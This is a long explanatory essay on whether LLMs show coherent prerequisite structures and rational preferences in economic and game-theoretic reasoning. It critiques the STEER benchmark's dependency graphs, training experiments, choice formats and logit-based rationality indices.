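An average would solve this problem. *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Cui, Do and Sachan, 2026) uses one for school mathematics. For each question that a model answers correctly, the paper calculates the share of its prerequisite questions that the model also answers correctly, then averages these shares. If the model gets four of a question's five prerequisites right, the share for that question is 0.8.

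This average has to be read alongside the model's overall accuracy, because a model that got a random 90% of all questions right would score about 0.9 even if its mistakes had nothing to do with the prerequisites. The share of questions with *all* their prerequisites satisfied is harder to interpret, because it falls as the number of prerequisites rises. The same model would satisfy all the prerequisites of a question about 81% of the time if there were two, and about 19% of the time if there were 16.

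Another reason GPT-4 Turbo's gap of 0.188 is hard to interpret is that both scores are close to chance. If the questions had two options, the model got about 53% right on iterated removal, the advanced element, and 44% on best response. The gap is therefore not evidence that the model mastered an advanced skill without the basics.

Random error also raises the sum, because it includes only the prerequisites that happen to score lower. If a model guessed on every question and each element had 500 two-option questions, each prerequisite would add about 0.025 on average. With twenty prerequisites, the expected total would be 0.5, even though the model's ability is the same on every element.

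### Is success without the prerequisites fragile?

Raman and colleagues accept that a model can be good at an advanced task and bad at the simpler tasks that make it up. They think this is probably undesirable, because the model might do worse if someone described the advanced task differently, for example in terms that involve the simpler tasks. Their argument seems to rest on three premises:

1. The model is good at the advanced task and bad at the prerequisite.
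2. Any method that works for every version of the advanced task uses the prerequisite.
3. Users are likely to present the task in versions where other methods fail.

If all three premises are true, the model must be using a method that works only for some versions, and it will eventually be given one where the method fails. But each premise can be false.

The test may measure the prerequisite badly. Raman and colleagues give best response as an example of an element at grade 9, yet they make it a prerequisite for iterated removal at grade 7. A low score on a hard test of a simple skill doesn't show that the model lacks the skill. In *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces*, Doignon and Falmagne (2015) warn that people make careless errors on types of problem they have mastered and can guess the answers to those they haven't. They advise against multiple choice because lucky guesses make the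 results unreliable, but STEER uses only multiple-choice questions.

An advanced question may also be easier for a model than the simpler questions leading up to it. *Hierarchical Deconstruction of LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes cases where models answered a deeper question well but failed a simpler one that led up to it. Two Llama models could explain why a certain kind of fraction is important for describing tangles, which are pieces of knots, but couldn't accurately describe how to construct a tangle from a given number. The models could have memorized the explanation, whereas describing the construction required precise steps. This supports the suspicion that some successes on advanced questions are shallow, but it also means that a question's place in a graph is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model.

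A model may be able to solve the problem without finding a dominated strategy. In the Sunday game, it could check all four cells and find that both businesses opening is the only outcome from which neither would want to switch. Whenever removing strictly worse actions leaves a single outcome, that outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, so both methods give the same answer. Checking the cells still requires working out best responses, so a low score on best response would be more worrying than a low score on dominated strategies.

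Doignon and Falmagne developed a theory of learning that allows a skill to have alternative sets of prerequisites. They give an example from ALEKS, an online teaching and assessment system. Before learning to graph a line from its equation, a student needs four basic skills, such as plotting a point and adding integers. The student must also be able *either* to graph integer functions *or* to multiply binomials and divide expressions with exponents. Ordinary arrows can't express this "or", and neither can STEER's graph. If we drew an arrow to every skill on both routes, we would wrongly conclude that a student who knew only one route had a gap.

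Cui and colleagues defend the second premise for mathematics by arguing that the dependencies come from mathematics itself and should therefore apply to any reliable reasoner, human or not. They say a model that fails at 3 + 3 but succeeds at 3 × 3 has probably memorized the product or matched a pattern. This is plausible, but many people also know their times tables by heart, and a memorized table is reliable for the products it contains. It would fail on 37 × 48, so whether memorization is a problem depends on how large the products will be.

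He et al. offer a more precise argument for steps in a calculation. If a mistake in the first step always spoils the final answer, a model can't fail that step more often than the whole task. A model that solves 80% of the tasks must get their first step right at least 80% of the time. If it scores only 40% on a separate test of that step, either the test uses different inputs or wording, or the model is solving the task some other way. The gap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

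Passing every prerequisite is weak evidence that a model can do the advanced task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, will complete a chain of 30 steps only about 74% of the time. He et al. also trained small models on tasks such as editing a list. Practice on single edits did little to help the models carry out a sequence of edits, but practice on sequences generally preserved or improved their ability to make single edits.

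Some agents may never face the difficult versions. An agent that sets prices with software might see every decision in the same table, with the same labels, so a method that works only for this table could serve it well for years. An agent that negotiates by email has to deal with wording chosen by the other side, which may be trying to confuse it.

The fragility argument is strongest when the agent will face varied questions and the step is one the model can't avoid, tested in the same format and at a suitable level of difficulty. The argument would also be easy to test directly. Researchers could reword the advanced questions that a model answers correctly to bring out the prerequisite it seems to lack, then see whether its accuracy falls more than that of a model that has the prerequisite.

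### Other ways to obtain a graph

Educational researchers have studied prerequisites for much longer. In 1985, Doignon and Falmagne founded knowledge space theory, which describes a student by the set of problem types they have mastered, called their knowledge state. If adding fractions requires multiplication, for example, any knowledge state that includes adding fractions also includes multiplication. In one ALEKS example with ten types of algebra problem, only 34 of the 1,024 possible sets are knowledge states.

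To find the states, researchers ask experienced teachers whether a student who has just failed one type of problem is practically certain to fail another. They tell the teachers to ignore careless errors and lucky guesses. If the answer is yes, the first type is a prerequisite for the second. The researchers don't have to ask about every pair, because if failing A means failing B, and failing B means failing C, then failing A means failing C.

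According to *Learning Sequences* (2008), the 2006 version of ALEKS represented prerequisites as a simple order of this kind, which can't describe alternative routes. Researchers looked for those routes in students' results. If students who fail both A and B nearly always fail C, but students who fail only one of them often pass C, then A and B are probably alternative ways to reach C. Doignon and Falmagne report that adding information about such pairs removed 99% of the false states in realistic cases.

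Researchers can check this approach's predictions. When ALEKS judged that a student was ready to learn a type of problem, the student succeeded about 93% of the time. ALEKS also asks each student an extra question that doesn't affect the assessment, and researchers compare the student's answer with the predicted one. Over 125,786 assessments, the typical correlation between the two was 0.43 or 0.68, depending on the measure.

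In principle, researchers could build a graph for language models in the same way, treating each model as a student. They could check whether models that fail best response nearly always fail iterated removal too. But Raman and colleagues tested only 14 models, and several belonged to the same family, so they were hardly independent. A graph based on human students might also be wrong for models, which learn in a different order and from different material.

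Cui and colleagues start with the links experts have already made between the 480 concepts in New York State's mathematics standards. They then have GPT-4.1-mini label the concepts in each question. One question counts as a prerequisite for another only if each of its concepts leads to some concept in the other. This strict rule avoids many false links, but it can't correct a wrong label. The researchers checked 400 questions and found that the labels were right for 317, or about 79%.

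A language model can also propose the links, which is much cheaper than hiring experts. In *CurLL* (Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemma model linked more than 1,300 skills from the curricula of young children and rated the strength of each link from 1 to 5. Most links ran from earlier to later stages of childhood. A few ran from later to earlier stages, including one that made an English skill a prerequisite for a science skill from the year before. Kalyan and colleagues regard these as errors. Such errors are easy to spot when each skill is tied to an age, but they would be harder to spot in STEER, whose elements have only partly arbitrary grades.

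Le and Abel (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Prerequisite Skills?*, compared 13 models with experts on 3,196 skills from a European catalogue of skills and occupations. The best models' lists of prerequisites closely resembled the experts'. But Le and Abel measured how similar the lists were in meaning, and a related skill isn't necessarily a prerequisite. In their example, experts say that machine learning requires linear algebra, probability theory, calculus and basic programming. A model that left out calculus and added data structures might still get credit for staying on the subject, even though a dependency graph built from its list would have one missing arrow and one doubtful one.

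He et al. draw a separate graph for each task instead of making general claims about skills. Suppose a model starts with the list [1, 2, 3] and has to insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0, and insert 5 at position 1, counting positions from zero. The list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], then [2, 5, 4, 3]. Each edit needs the list that the previous one produced, so the dependencies in the graph are indisputable.

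A graph of this kind for the Sunday game would lead from the bakery's payoffs to its dominated strategy, and from there to the café's best response. It would leave out transitivity, menu independence and false beliefs. It would also describe only one way of solving the game. A model that checked all four cells would need a different graph, and we couldn't tell from a model's answer alone which method it had used.

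## Whether test results follow the dependencies

If the arrows in STEER's graph describe how language models solve problems, a model should rarely do better on an advanced element than on its prerequisites. Teaching the model a missing prerequisite should also improve its performance on the advanced element. The published scores are mostly consistent with the first prediction, but they would also be consistent with many incorrect graphs. Evidence on the second prediction comes mainly from tasks outside economics.

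### STEER's results in 2024

Raman and colleagues tested 14 models on a total of 134,750 questions. GPT-4 Turbo did best, answering 63.6% correctly. Scores fell as the grade level rose, and from grade 9 up the models did little better than guessing. They almost always scored lower on advanced elements than on their prerequisites, as expected from the graph.

This is weak evidence for the arrows, because any arrow from a hard element to an easy one would pass the same test. Suppose someone made spelling "cat" a prerequisite for choosing an auction format. Models spell "cat" more reliably than they choose auction formats, so the scores would fit the arrow even though the two skills are unrelated.

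Low scores at the higher grades also make the dependencies hard to test. If a model is guessing on both an element and its prerequisite, any difference between the two scores is due to chance. The order of the scores is informative only when the model is somewhere between guessing and mastery, which excludes most of the results from grade 9 upwards.

The order may also depend on how the researchers worded their prompts. For instance, GPT-4 Turbo's scores on avoiding the reflection and certainty effects rose by more than 0.4 when it explained its reasoning first. A change that large could easily move an element's score from below its prerequisite's score to above it.

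### Exceptions to the expected order

Raman and colleagues report one exception. Models did worse on the iterated removal of dominated strategies than on finding a pure Nash equilibrium, although the graph makes the first a prerequisite for the second. The researchers kept the dependency and attributed the result to the Nash test, because a model could answer its questions without using iterated removal.

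The two-driver game fits this explanation because it has no dominated strategies to remove. But the explanation also counts against the arrow. If models can answer an ordinary Nash question without iterated removal, then iterated removal isn't a prerequisite for finding Nash equilibria in general. Checking every cell takes longer in a larger game, but it still works.

A model may also recognize a famous game and remember its equilibrium. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, on well-known games and on tables of random payoffs. The model did very well on the well-known games. With random payoffs, the best of its four attempts came close to an equilibrium in only 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Many of these games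 have no pure equilibrium, so they were harder than STEER's questions in other ways too. Still, the gap suggests that a good score on familiar games is weak evidence that a model can work out an equilibrium.

STEER's own figures contain another reversal. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo both scored lower on best response than on iterated removal, even though iterated removal is supposed to require best response. As the previous section explained, GPT-4 Turbo's scores on both were close to chance, and the best-response questions may have been harder.

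Newer research may show a similar reversal. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*, reports on a study in which models often beat people at games that require iterative reasoning but failed to identify dominant strategies, which are actions that are best whatever the other players do. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) cites similar evidence that models play closer to the Nash equilibrium than people do in games such as guessing two-thirds of the average.

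The guessing game, in which the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins, shows how a model can be good at iterative reasoning but fail to spot a dominant strategy. With many players, a sophisticated player reasons from 50 to 33 to 22 and so on. With only two, the lower number always wins, so choosing 0 is a dominant strategy and neither player needs to predict the other's choice. A model that has read many accounts of the game might reproduce the sequence without noticing this. But a model that outperforms people at iterative reasoning isn't necessarily better at it than at spotting dominant strategies, because people may find the iterative games especially hard.

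### What newer models can do

In STEER-ME, Raman and colleagues found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview was the most accurate model on all 13 elements they tested it on. It did well even at profit maximization, where every other model scored close to chance.

Some of the other models' mistakes had little to do with missing prerequisites. One element is finding the cheapest way to reach a given level of utility. In about half of their wrong answers, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead correctly worked out how to get the most utility from a fixed budget. A developer who traced this failure back through the element's prerequisites might find nothing wrong with them.

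The best models of 2026 are much stronger at games. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 50 program-generated betting games, so the models couldn't have memorized the solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, though its lead over the next three models was too small to be certain. In 27 games with known equilibria, the leading models did as well as equilibrium play would, while weaker models lost to it. Against a computer program, models earned about 0.7 more chips per game when they were told the program's strategy. They could evidently use knowledge of an opponent to choose a better response, a skill on which GPT-4 Turbo had scored below chance.

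Even so, models don't always follow the equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other if they differ. Suppose the matcher gets $4 for matching on heads and $1 for matching on tails, and the opponent gets $1 whenever the choices differ. The matcher should still play heads exactly half the time, because the opponent could exploit any other pattern. The opponent has to adjust by playing heads only 20% of the time, which makes heads and tails equally good for the matcher.

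*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested six models with reasoning on games of this kind and found that their play changed with their own payoffs, although their equilibrium play would not. A matcher who plays heads more often because heads has the higher payoff is responding sensibly to an opponent who chooses at random. The models may therefore be able to find a best response but not the equilibrium, as we would expect from the graph, where best response comes before equilibrium.

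### What the exponents correlation shows

STEER-ME also tests a single dependency more directly, by comparing economic questions that involve exponents with linear versions of the same tasks. The questions with exponents use Cobb–Douglas functions, in which a firm's output might be, for example, the square root of its labour multiplied by the square root of its machinery. The correlation of 0.774 reported earlier means that skill on a separate test of exponents statistically accounts for about 60% of the variation in the gap between a model's accuracy on the two versions.

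Comparing the two versions is a good idea, because a model that doesn't understand profit should fail both. The researchers divided each model's score on exponents by its average accuracy on the benchmark, so that a model wouldn't look good at exponents just because it was good at everything. But this adjustment can itself create a correlation, as two invented models show.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
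|---|---|---|
| Separate test of exponents | 60% | 60% |
| Economic tasks with exponents | 50% | 50% |
| Linear versions of those tasks | 60% | 80% |
| Average on the whole benchmark | 55% | 70% |
| Exponents score divided by average | 1.09 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy with exponents divided by linear accuracy | 0.83 | 0.63 |

The models are equally good at every task that involves exponents, but Model 2 is better at the linear tasks, which lowers both of its ratios. Model 1 therefore seems to have more skill with exponents and to lose less accuracy when they appear. Many pairs like this would produce a strong correlation even if all the models had the same skill with exponents. Raman and colleagues describe the gap as a ratio in one place and as a difference in another, but the same problem arises with differences, since Model 1 loses 10 percentage points and Model 2 loses 30.

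The graph also has fewer models than points, because each point is one model's result on one task and the same model appears several times with the same exponents score. The reported p-value corresponds to about 33 points. Treating them as independent makes the result look more certain than it is.

Two skills can be correlated across models without either depending on the other. For example, training a model on more mathematics might separately improve its ability to work with exponents and its economics. Shadarevian and colleagues found that their ranking of models on betting games also predicted performance in a board game, a market and a negotiation. If models have a general strategic ability, scores on almost any two strategic elements will tend to rise together.

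A real prerequisite can also produce a weak correlation. Suppose eight of ten models pass an arithmetic test, and only one model, which is among those eight, passes a test of auction design. The correlation between passing the two tests is only 0.17, because most models that can do arithmetic still can't design auctions. Looking for models that pass the advanced test but fail the basic one is a more useful way to check for a prerequisite.

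Faults in the test can distort a correlation further. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, corrected their earlier results from 1,855 games. A limit on answer length had caused some models to return nothing, and the software had silently filled in fixed moves. After removing those moves, they could no longer establish the correlation they had reported between abilities.

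### Can models combine the skills they learn?

Training experiments provide better evidence because researchers can change one skill and see what happens to another. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) used invented biographies to train a small model to recall facts from training and to find new facts in the prompt. They then asked questions that needed both skills, such as the occupation of the business partner of a company's new chief editor. The prompt might name the editor, but the model had to remember who the partner was and what the partner's occupation was.

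A model trained on each skill separately correctly answered 24% to 35% of the combined questions, depending on how unfamiliar they were. The researchers then trained it on 12,800 combined questions with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and its accuracy nearly doubled. The same training produced much smaller improvements in models with only one of the skills, and in models that had reached a similar starting score by practising a small number of combined questions directly.

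This is close to a causal test of a prerequisite, since the models had the same final training and differed only in what they had learned before. A model trained only to read the prompt had presumably never learned the facts it was supposed to recall, so it was bound to fail. The model that knew those facts but hadn't practised finding others in the prompt provides a better test of whether that skill matters.

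In the experiments by He and colleagues from the previous section, the gap between models trained on single steps and models trained on whole tasks was widest when a task split into branches and the model had to combine their results. Models were almost perfect at the single steps, but those trained only on single steps scored near zero on the longer problems. In a pilot study, single-step practice also transferred poorly when a model had to call several software tools to answer one request.

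This is partly because small errors add up over a long chain of steps. Errors are more likely if a long task includes situations that rarely appear in single-step practice. For example, a model might be good at finding dominated strategies in a game's complete payoff table but lose track of which rows are left after crossing one out.

Both experiments suggest that component skills can help a model learn a combined task, but that the model may still need practice at combining them. Repairing a missing prerequisite may therefore not improve the advanced element by itself. Training also doesn't have to follow the graph from simple to advanced, since He and colleagues found that practice on whole tasks usually preserved or improved performance on the single steps.

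Nie and colleagues' work suggests that this can happen in game theory too. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on the equilibria of random games with two or three actions per player, then enlarged three-action games to twelve actions per player by adding dominated actions. The trained model came close to an equilibrium in 95% of these games, compared with 1% of ordinary random games of the same size. When the researchers gave the added actions random payoffs instead, it succeeded in only 6%. Without the training, the model failed on all three kinds of twelve-action game.

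The model had no specific training in removing dominated actions, so it seems to have learned to ignore them while learning to find equilibria. It had some opportunity to practise, because about two-thirds of random zero-sum games with two actions per player contain a dominated action. The test was also fairly easy, because the payoffs in the added rows were lower than any in the original game. The model could have ignored those rows just because their numbers were low, without checking whether they were dominated.

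### How to test an arrow

A similar experiment could test STEER's arrow from iterated removal to finding dominated strategies. A researcher would make two copies of a model that is mediocre at both. The first copy would practise finding dominated strategies, and the second would do the same amount of practice on an unrelated task with the same tables, such as adding up payoffs. Neither would practise iterated removal. Suppose both copies start at 40% on iterated removal, and the first reaches 65% while the second reaches 50%. Practice with tables would then account for 10 points of the first copy's improvement, and learning about dominance for the other 15.

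The researcher would need to repeat the training several times. When Nie and colleagues trained the same model three times with one of their methods, changing only the random seed, its success rates on games with five actions per player were 58%, 40% and 14%. A single run could therefore make a useless prerequisite look important, or the reverse.

Even a reliable improvement would show only that the prerequisite helps. To find out whether it is necessary, the researcher could train a third copy directly on iterated removal and then test it on dominated strategies. If the copy mastered iterated removal but still couldn't identify a dominated strategy in a suitably easy test, it would have learned another method.

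When a prerequisite is a step in a calculation, researchers can test its effect without training the model. In the Sunday game from the previous section, the prompt could include the fact that staying closed is a dominated strategy for the bakery. If hints like this raised accuracy on similar games from 50% to 90%, finding the dominated strategy would probably have been the main obstacle. This test also works on commercial models that outsiders can't retrain.

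*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) uses a comparable design. In one of its games, the 11–20 game, each player asks for an amount from 11 to 20 and receives it, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player. The best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on. In one version, the prompt describes how many steps ahead the opponent thinks. In the other, the model has to infer the number of steps from examples of the opponent's past choices. Comparing a model's accuracy in the two versions shows whether it struggles to infer how the opponent thinks or to calculate the best response.

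Arrows that reflect only the order in which topics are taught are the most likely to fail such tests. If a model could find pure Nash equilibria without being trained on iterated removal of dominated strategies, and that training didn't make it any better at finding them, researchers would have good reason to delete the arrow between the two.

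## What counts as a choice when a model produces text

All the tests described so far treat some part of a model's text as its choice. A researcher has to decide which part that is and what the model could have picked instead, and this decision changes what it means for the model's preferences to be complete.

### Five kinds of answer

A model given the earlier choice between $5 for certain (option A) and a 10% chance of $100 (option B) could respond in at least five ways.

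| Kind of answer | Menu | Choice | What completeness requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced letter | The labels A and B | The label with the higher logit | Nothing, since one logit is higher or they are equal |
| Sampled answer | The labels A and B | The share of answers that name each label | Every answer names a label |
| Written recommendation | Whatever the text considers | The option that a reader takes the text to recommend | The reader can identify a recommendation |
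| Refusal | The options, plus not choosing | Not choosing | Depends on the reason for the refusal |
| Action with a tool | The actions that the software and the budget allow | The actions the model takes | Nothing, if stopping counts as an action |

A model that must answer with a letter can't fail a test of completeness, the requirement that an agent be able to compare any two options. It would pass even if option A were "blue" and option B were "Tuesday", so passing isn't evidence that it can compare the two.

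Sampling the answer many times provides more information. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 68 are "B", 25 are "A" and seven ask for more details. The completeness score is then 93%, the share of answers that pick an option. The split between A and B might indicate a mild preference for the gamble, but this interpretation requires a theory of why the answers vary.

Most real advice is given in free text, not as a choice between lettered options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) cites a study of real conversations in which only 7.2% of requests resembled multiple-choice questions. Asked whether to take $5 or gamble, a model might tell the user to take the $5 if they need it for the bus home and to gamble otherwise. This is better advice than simply naming one option, but a strict reader would say that the model hasn't chosen. Interpreting free text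 also introduces errors. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used a model to grade written answers, and the model agreed with a human reviewer on 91.7% of a sample.

Wu and colleagues also describe a menu for an agent with tools. They gave agents research questions, a budget and a price list. A local keyword search costs 18 units, a wider web search 70 and an automated deep-research tool 260. The budget determines which of these the agent can afford, and the agent can stop at any time.

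The researchers tested GPT-5.4 on 115 questions designed to require deep research, at a total cost of about 322 units, with budgets of 202, 370 and 644. It used deep research on none of the questions at the lowest budget, one at the middle and three at the highest. An economist who saw only these actions could not tell whether GPT-5.4 preferred saving its budget to answering correctly or failed to notice that it lacked evidence. Because every sequence of actions counts as a choice, completeness is guaranteed, and a model that never considered an option looks the same as one that rejected it.

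### Refusals and missing preferences

A refusal could mean that the model is indifferent, that it can't compare the options, that it needs more information, or that its developer trained it not to take sides. Of these, only an inability to compare the options is a clear violation of completeness. Indifference satisfies completeness, because "equally good" is a ranking.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, gave 24 models pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of picking one. Depending on the model, 48.2% to 100% of answers were neutral, and a forced-choice format would have recorded a preference in each of these cases.

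Dropping neutral answers to the abstract questions about values made the remaining answers better predictors of what models chose in concrete dilemmas where they had to pick a side. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation between the value rankings from the questions and those from the dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This suggests that many forced answers to the abstract questions had reflected weak preferences or none. When models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they gave so few decisive answers.

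A forced answer may not reflect a decisive judgment in people either. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes an interview in which a participant had to choose whether a kidney should go to someone who would live 10 more years and had one dependent, or to someone who would live 20 more years and had none. The paper argues that forcing an answer to such a question treats a choice made under internal conflict as a decisive judgment.

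Researchers can investigate a neutral answer by slightly improving one option. Suppose a model calls two jobs equal, and the researcher then adds $100 to the salary of one. If the model was indifferent, it should now prefer that job. If it can't compare the jobs, it may still decline to choose, since an extra $100 is unlikely to make them comparable. But a model that has learned never to recommend jobs would also decline, so the test can't distinguish a missing preference from a trained refusal.

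Models can also give a definite answer when they shouldn't. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes preferences that leave two bundles of goods unranked, so the right answer is "can't decide". Two models almost never gave this answer, although they were right on every matched comparison that had a definite answer. A model may therefore fail to report a gap in someone else's preferences, which would be a serious fault in an agent that shops for a customer.

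### Token sampling as a random utility model

Buchanan and Foster avoid interpreting text by restricting the model to one token. They prove that sampling this token has exactly the same form as the random utility model, which economists use to explain why people don't always make the same choice.

In that model, an agent's utility for each option has a systematic part and a random part, and the agent picks the option with the highest total. In Buchanan and Foster's version, the systematic part is the logit uᵢ, and temperature τ scales the random part εᵢ:

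Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ

Each εᵢ is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. With two options, the agent picks B when u_B + τε_B is greater than u_A + τε_A, or equivalently when

ε_A − ε_B < (u_B − u_A)/τ

The difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows a known curve, the logistic distribution, so the probability of picking B is

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_B − u_A)/τ))

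In the first section's example, the logits for A and B were 1 and 2. At a temperature of 1, this formula gives B a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, the same as the softmax. Buchanan and Foster's proof covers the whole vocabulary, so software could add Gumbel noise to every logit and output the token with the highest total without changing the probabilities of its answers.

Economists who study people can't observe u and have to assume a distribution for the noise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that Gaussian noise gives a different model of choice, and that developers use the two-option formula above, under the name Bradley–Terry, to fine-tune models such as ChatGPT on human feedback. When a language model chooses tokens, the sampling rule determines which formula applies, and anyone with access to the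 weights can compute u directly.

The noise in a random utility model also means something different for language models than for people. In people, it stands for moods, lapses of attention and anything else the researcher can't see. In Buchanan and Foster's account, it is only the software's random draw, which disappears at a temperature of zero. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) treats the noise as unobserved differences between the dilemmas that a language model faces. On this reading, the random utility model still makes sense at a temperature of zero, because a single utility function won't fit every dilemma perfectly even if the language model never varies its answers.

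### Six indices for one-token choices

The random utility formula applies to every token a model produces, including a choice between "the" and "a", so the fact that it applies isn't evidence of economic preferences. Buchanan and Foster therefore test whether a model's logits on different menus are consistent with one another. They use the investment choices from the first section, which twelve models made by producing a single token without reasoning. Each portfolio had an expected return between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation (a measure of risk) between 10% and 55%. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4, all at a temperature of 1.

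The researchers read the logits of the seven open models directly. For most of the five closed models, they estimated probabilities by asking each question 20 to 50 times. They also presented each menu in mirrored form, with the labels swapped, to separate a preference for a portfolio from position bias, which is a preference for a label or a place in the list.

Suppose the logit for A is 1.5 higher than the logit for B in the original order and 0.5 lower after the swap. The portfolio first labelled A then has an advantage of ½(1.5 + 0.5) = 1, and the label A has an advantage of ½(1.5 − 0.5) = 0.5. Most of the six indices use only the portfolio's advantage.

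| Index | What the researchers test | How they score it | Range across the 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All menus with two options | The total probability of the labels on the menu | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | The same portfolio under both labels | 1 if the labels are equally likely, 0 if one gets all the probability | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | One portfolio has a higher return and lower risk | The share of menus on which it is more likely | 1.000 for all |
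| Transitivity | Three pairs, where the first two choices imply a ranking | The share of cases in which the third choice agrees | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | A portfolio changes in steps from worse than a reference portfolio to better | The share of paths on which the model's preference switches | 1.000 for all |
| Odds invariance | A third portfolio joins that is worse than both others | 1 if the odds between the original two stay the same, lower if they change | 0.122 to 0.920 |

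Some of these names are misleading, such as completeness, which here measures how much probability a model puts on the listed options, not whether it can compare them. Llama 3.1 70B had the lowest score because about a quarter of its probability went to other tokens. Some models often begin with a formatting symbol such as an asterisk, which lowers the score just as a refusal would.

In textbooks, reflexivity is the trivial requirement that every option is at least as good as itself. Buchanan and Foster turn it into a test of position bias. If the probabilities of two labels for the same portfolio are P(A) and P(B), the score is

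1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

A model that answers "A" 90% of the time and "B" 10% of the time scores 0.2. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, so they nearly always picked the same label.

A model must be risk-averse to satisfy monotonicity, but Buchanan and Foster acknowledge that rationality alone does not require risk aversion. The perfect scores are therefore stronger evidence of sensible investing than of consistency.

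The perfect continuity scores are also weak evidence because a model that jumped suddenly from one strong preference to the opposite would still pass, as it would in Tak and colleagues' test.

Transitivity is a more informative test, because a model that chose at random would agree with the implied ranking only half the time. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored lowest, at 0.857, although the paper's text gives the lowest score as 0.957. Haiku's choices were circular in about one in seven cases. Some of these circles may be due to chance, since the researchers estimated its preferences from 25 answers per menu.

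### Odds invariance and the size of the logits

The index for odds invariance compares the odds before and after a clearly worse portfolio joins the menu. Suppose a model picks A 60% of the time and B 40%. With the third portfolio available, it picks A 70% of the time, B 29% and the new portfolio 1%. The odds of A over B were 60/40 = 1.5 and are now 70/29, or about 2.41, so they have grown by a factor of 1.61. The index is

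2 / (1 + 1.61) ≈ 0.77

The number added to 1 is the factor by which the odds grew or shrank, so a change in either direction lowers the score.

Gemma 4's score of 0.122 means the odds change by a factor of about 15, enough to turn 60 to 40 into 96 to 4. Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.920 means a factor of about 1.17, which would turn 60 to 40 into 64 to 36. In both examples the model still prefers A.

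These scores also depend on the temperature. Doubling it from 1 to 2 halves the differences between the scaled logits, so the factor of 1.61 falls to its square root, 1.27. The index rises from 0.77 to 0.88, although the logits themselves are the same.

For the same reason, a model whose logits barely respond to the portfolios can score well. The three models whose logits responded least to a portfolio's value scored 0.920, 0.824 and 0.763, among the four highest scores. Gemma 4's logits responded most, and it scored lowest. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is an exception, since its logits responded strongly and it still scored 0.802. Llama 3.1 8B's high score may therefore reflect weak preferences rather than unusually stable ones.

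Buchanan and Foster suggest that position bias makes models sensitive to extra options, because models with severe bias had the worst violations. But across all twelve models, the correlation between reflexivity and odds invariance is only about 0.24. Gemma 2 has little position bias but a poor odds invariance score (0.327), while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has strong position bias but a good score.

### When position bias matters

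Buchanan and Foster conclude that a bias toward one label has no economic consequence, because it affects choices only when both labels stand for the same portfolio. Their appendix contradicts this. They counted how often the seven open models picked the same label in both the original and the mirrored order. In those cases, position decided the outcome.

| Menu | Choices decided by position |
|---|---|
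| One portfolio has a higher return and lower risk | 0% |
| One has a higher return, the other lower risk | 14% |
| The two have about equal utility for the model | 42% |

When the options are about equally good for the model, picking the worse one matters little by the model's own standards. It may matter more to the owner, whose preferences can differ from the model's. A fund manager who could choose where their fund appears in the list of options could also win business without offering a better fund.

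Mirroring lets researchers remove position bias from their estimates but not from the model, which will normally see a menu in only one order when it makes a real decision.

### Is a logit a utility?

Buchanan and Foster don't claim that the logit is the utility itself. They assume that it equals the portfolio's utility multiplied by a constant, plus a number that is the same for every token in that prompt. The added number cancels out when they compare options. The utility function they fit is

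V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and a higher β means more aversion to risk.

This function explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open models' logit differences on menus selected to make the estimates precise, but only 48% to 71% on randomly selected menus. It captures large differences between portfolios much better than smaller ones.

The researchers also checked that their method can recover a known preference. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to produce the logit differences of an investor with a chosen β, then tested them on new menus. For targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. An owner could use the same training to give an agent a particular attitude to risk. But recovering β from a model trained to follow a utility function doesn't show that models without this training follow one.

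Position bias is the strongest reason not to equate logits with utilities. A utility should belong to the portfolio, but the logit belongs to the token "A", so the same portfolio gets a different logit when it is labelled "B". Rewording the same information and presenting it as a compact table also reduced Llama 3.1 8B's estimated β to about a sixtieth of its original value.

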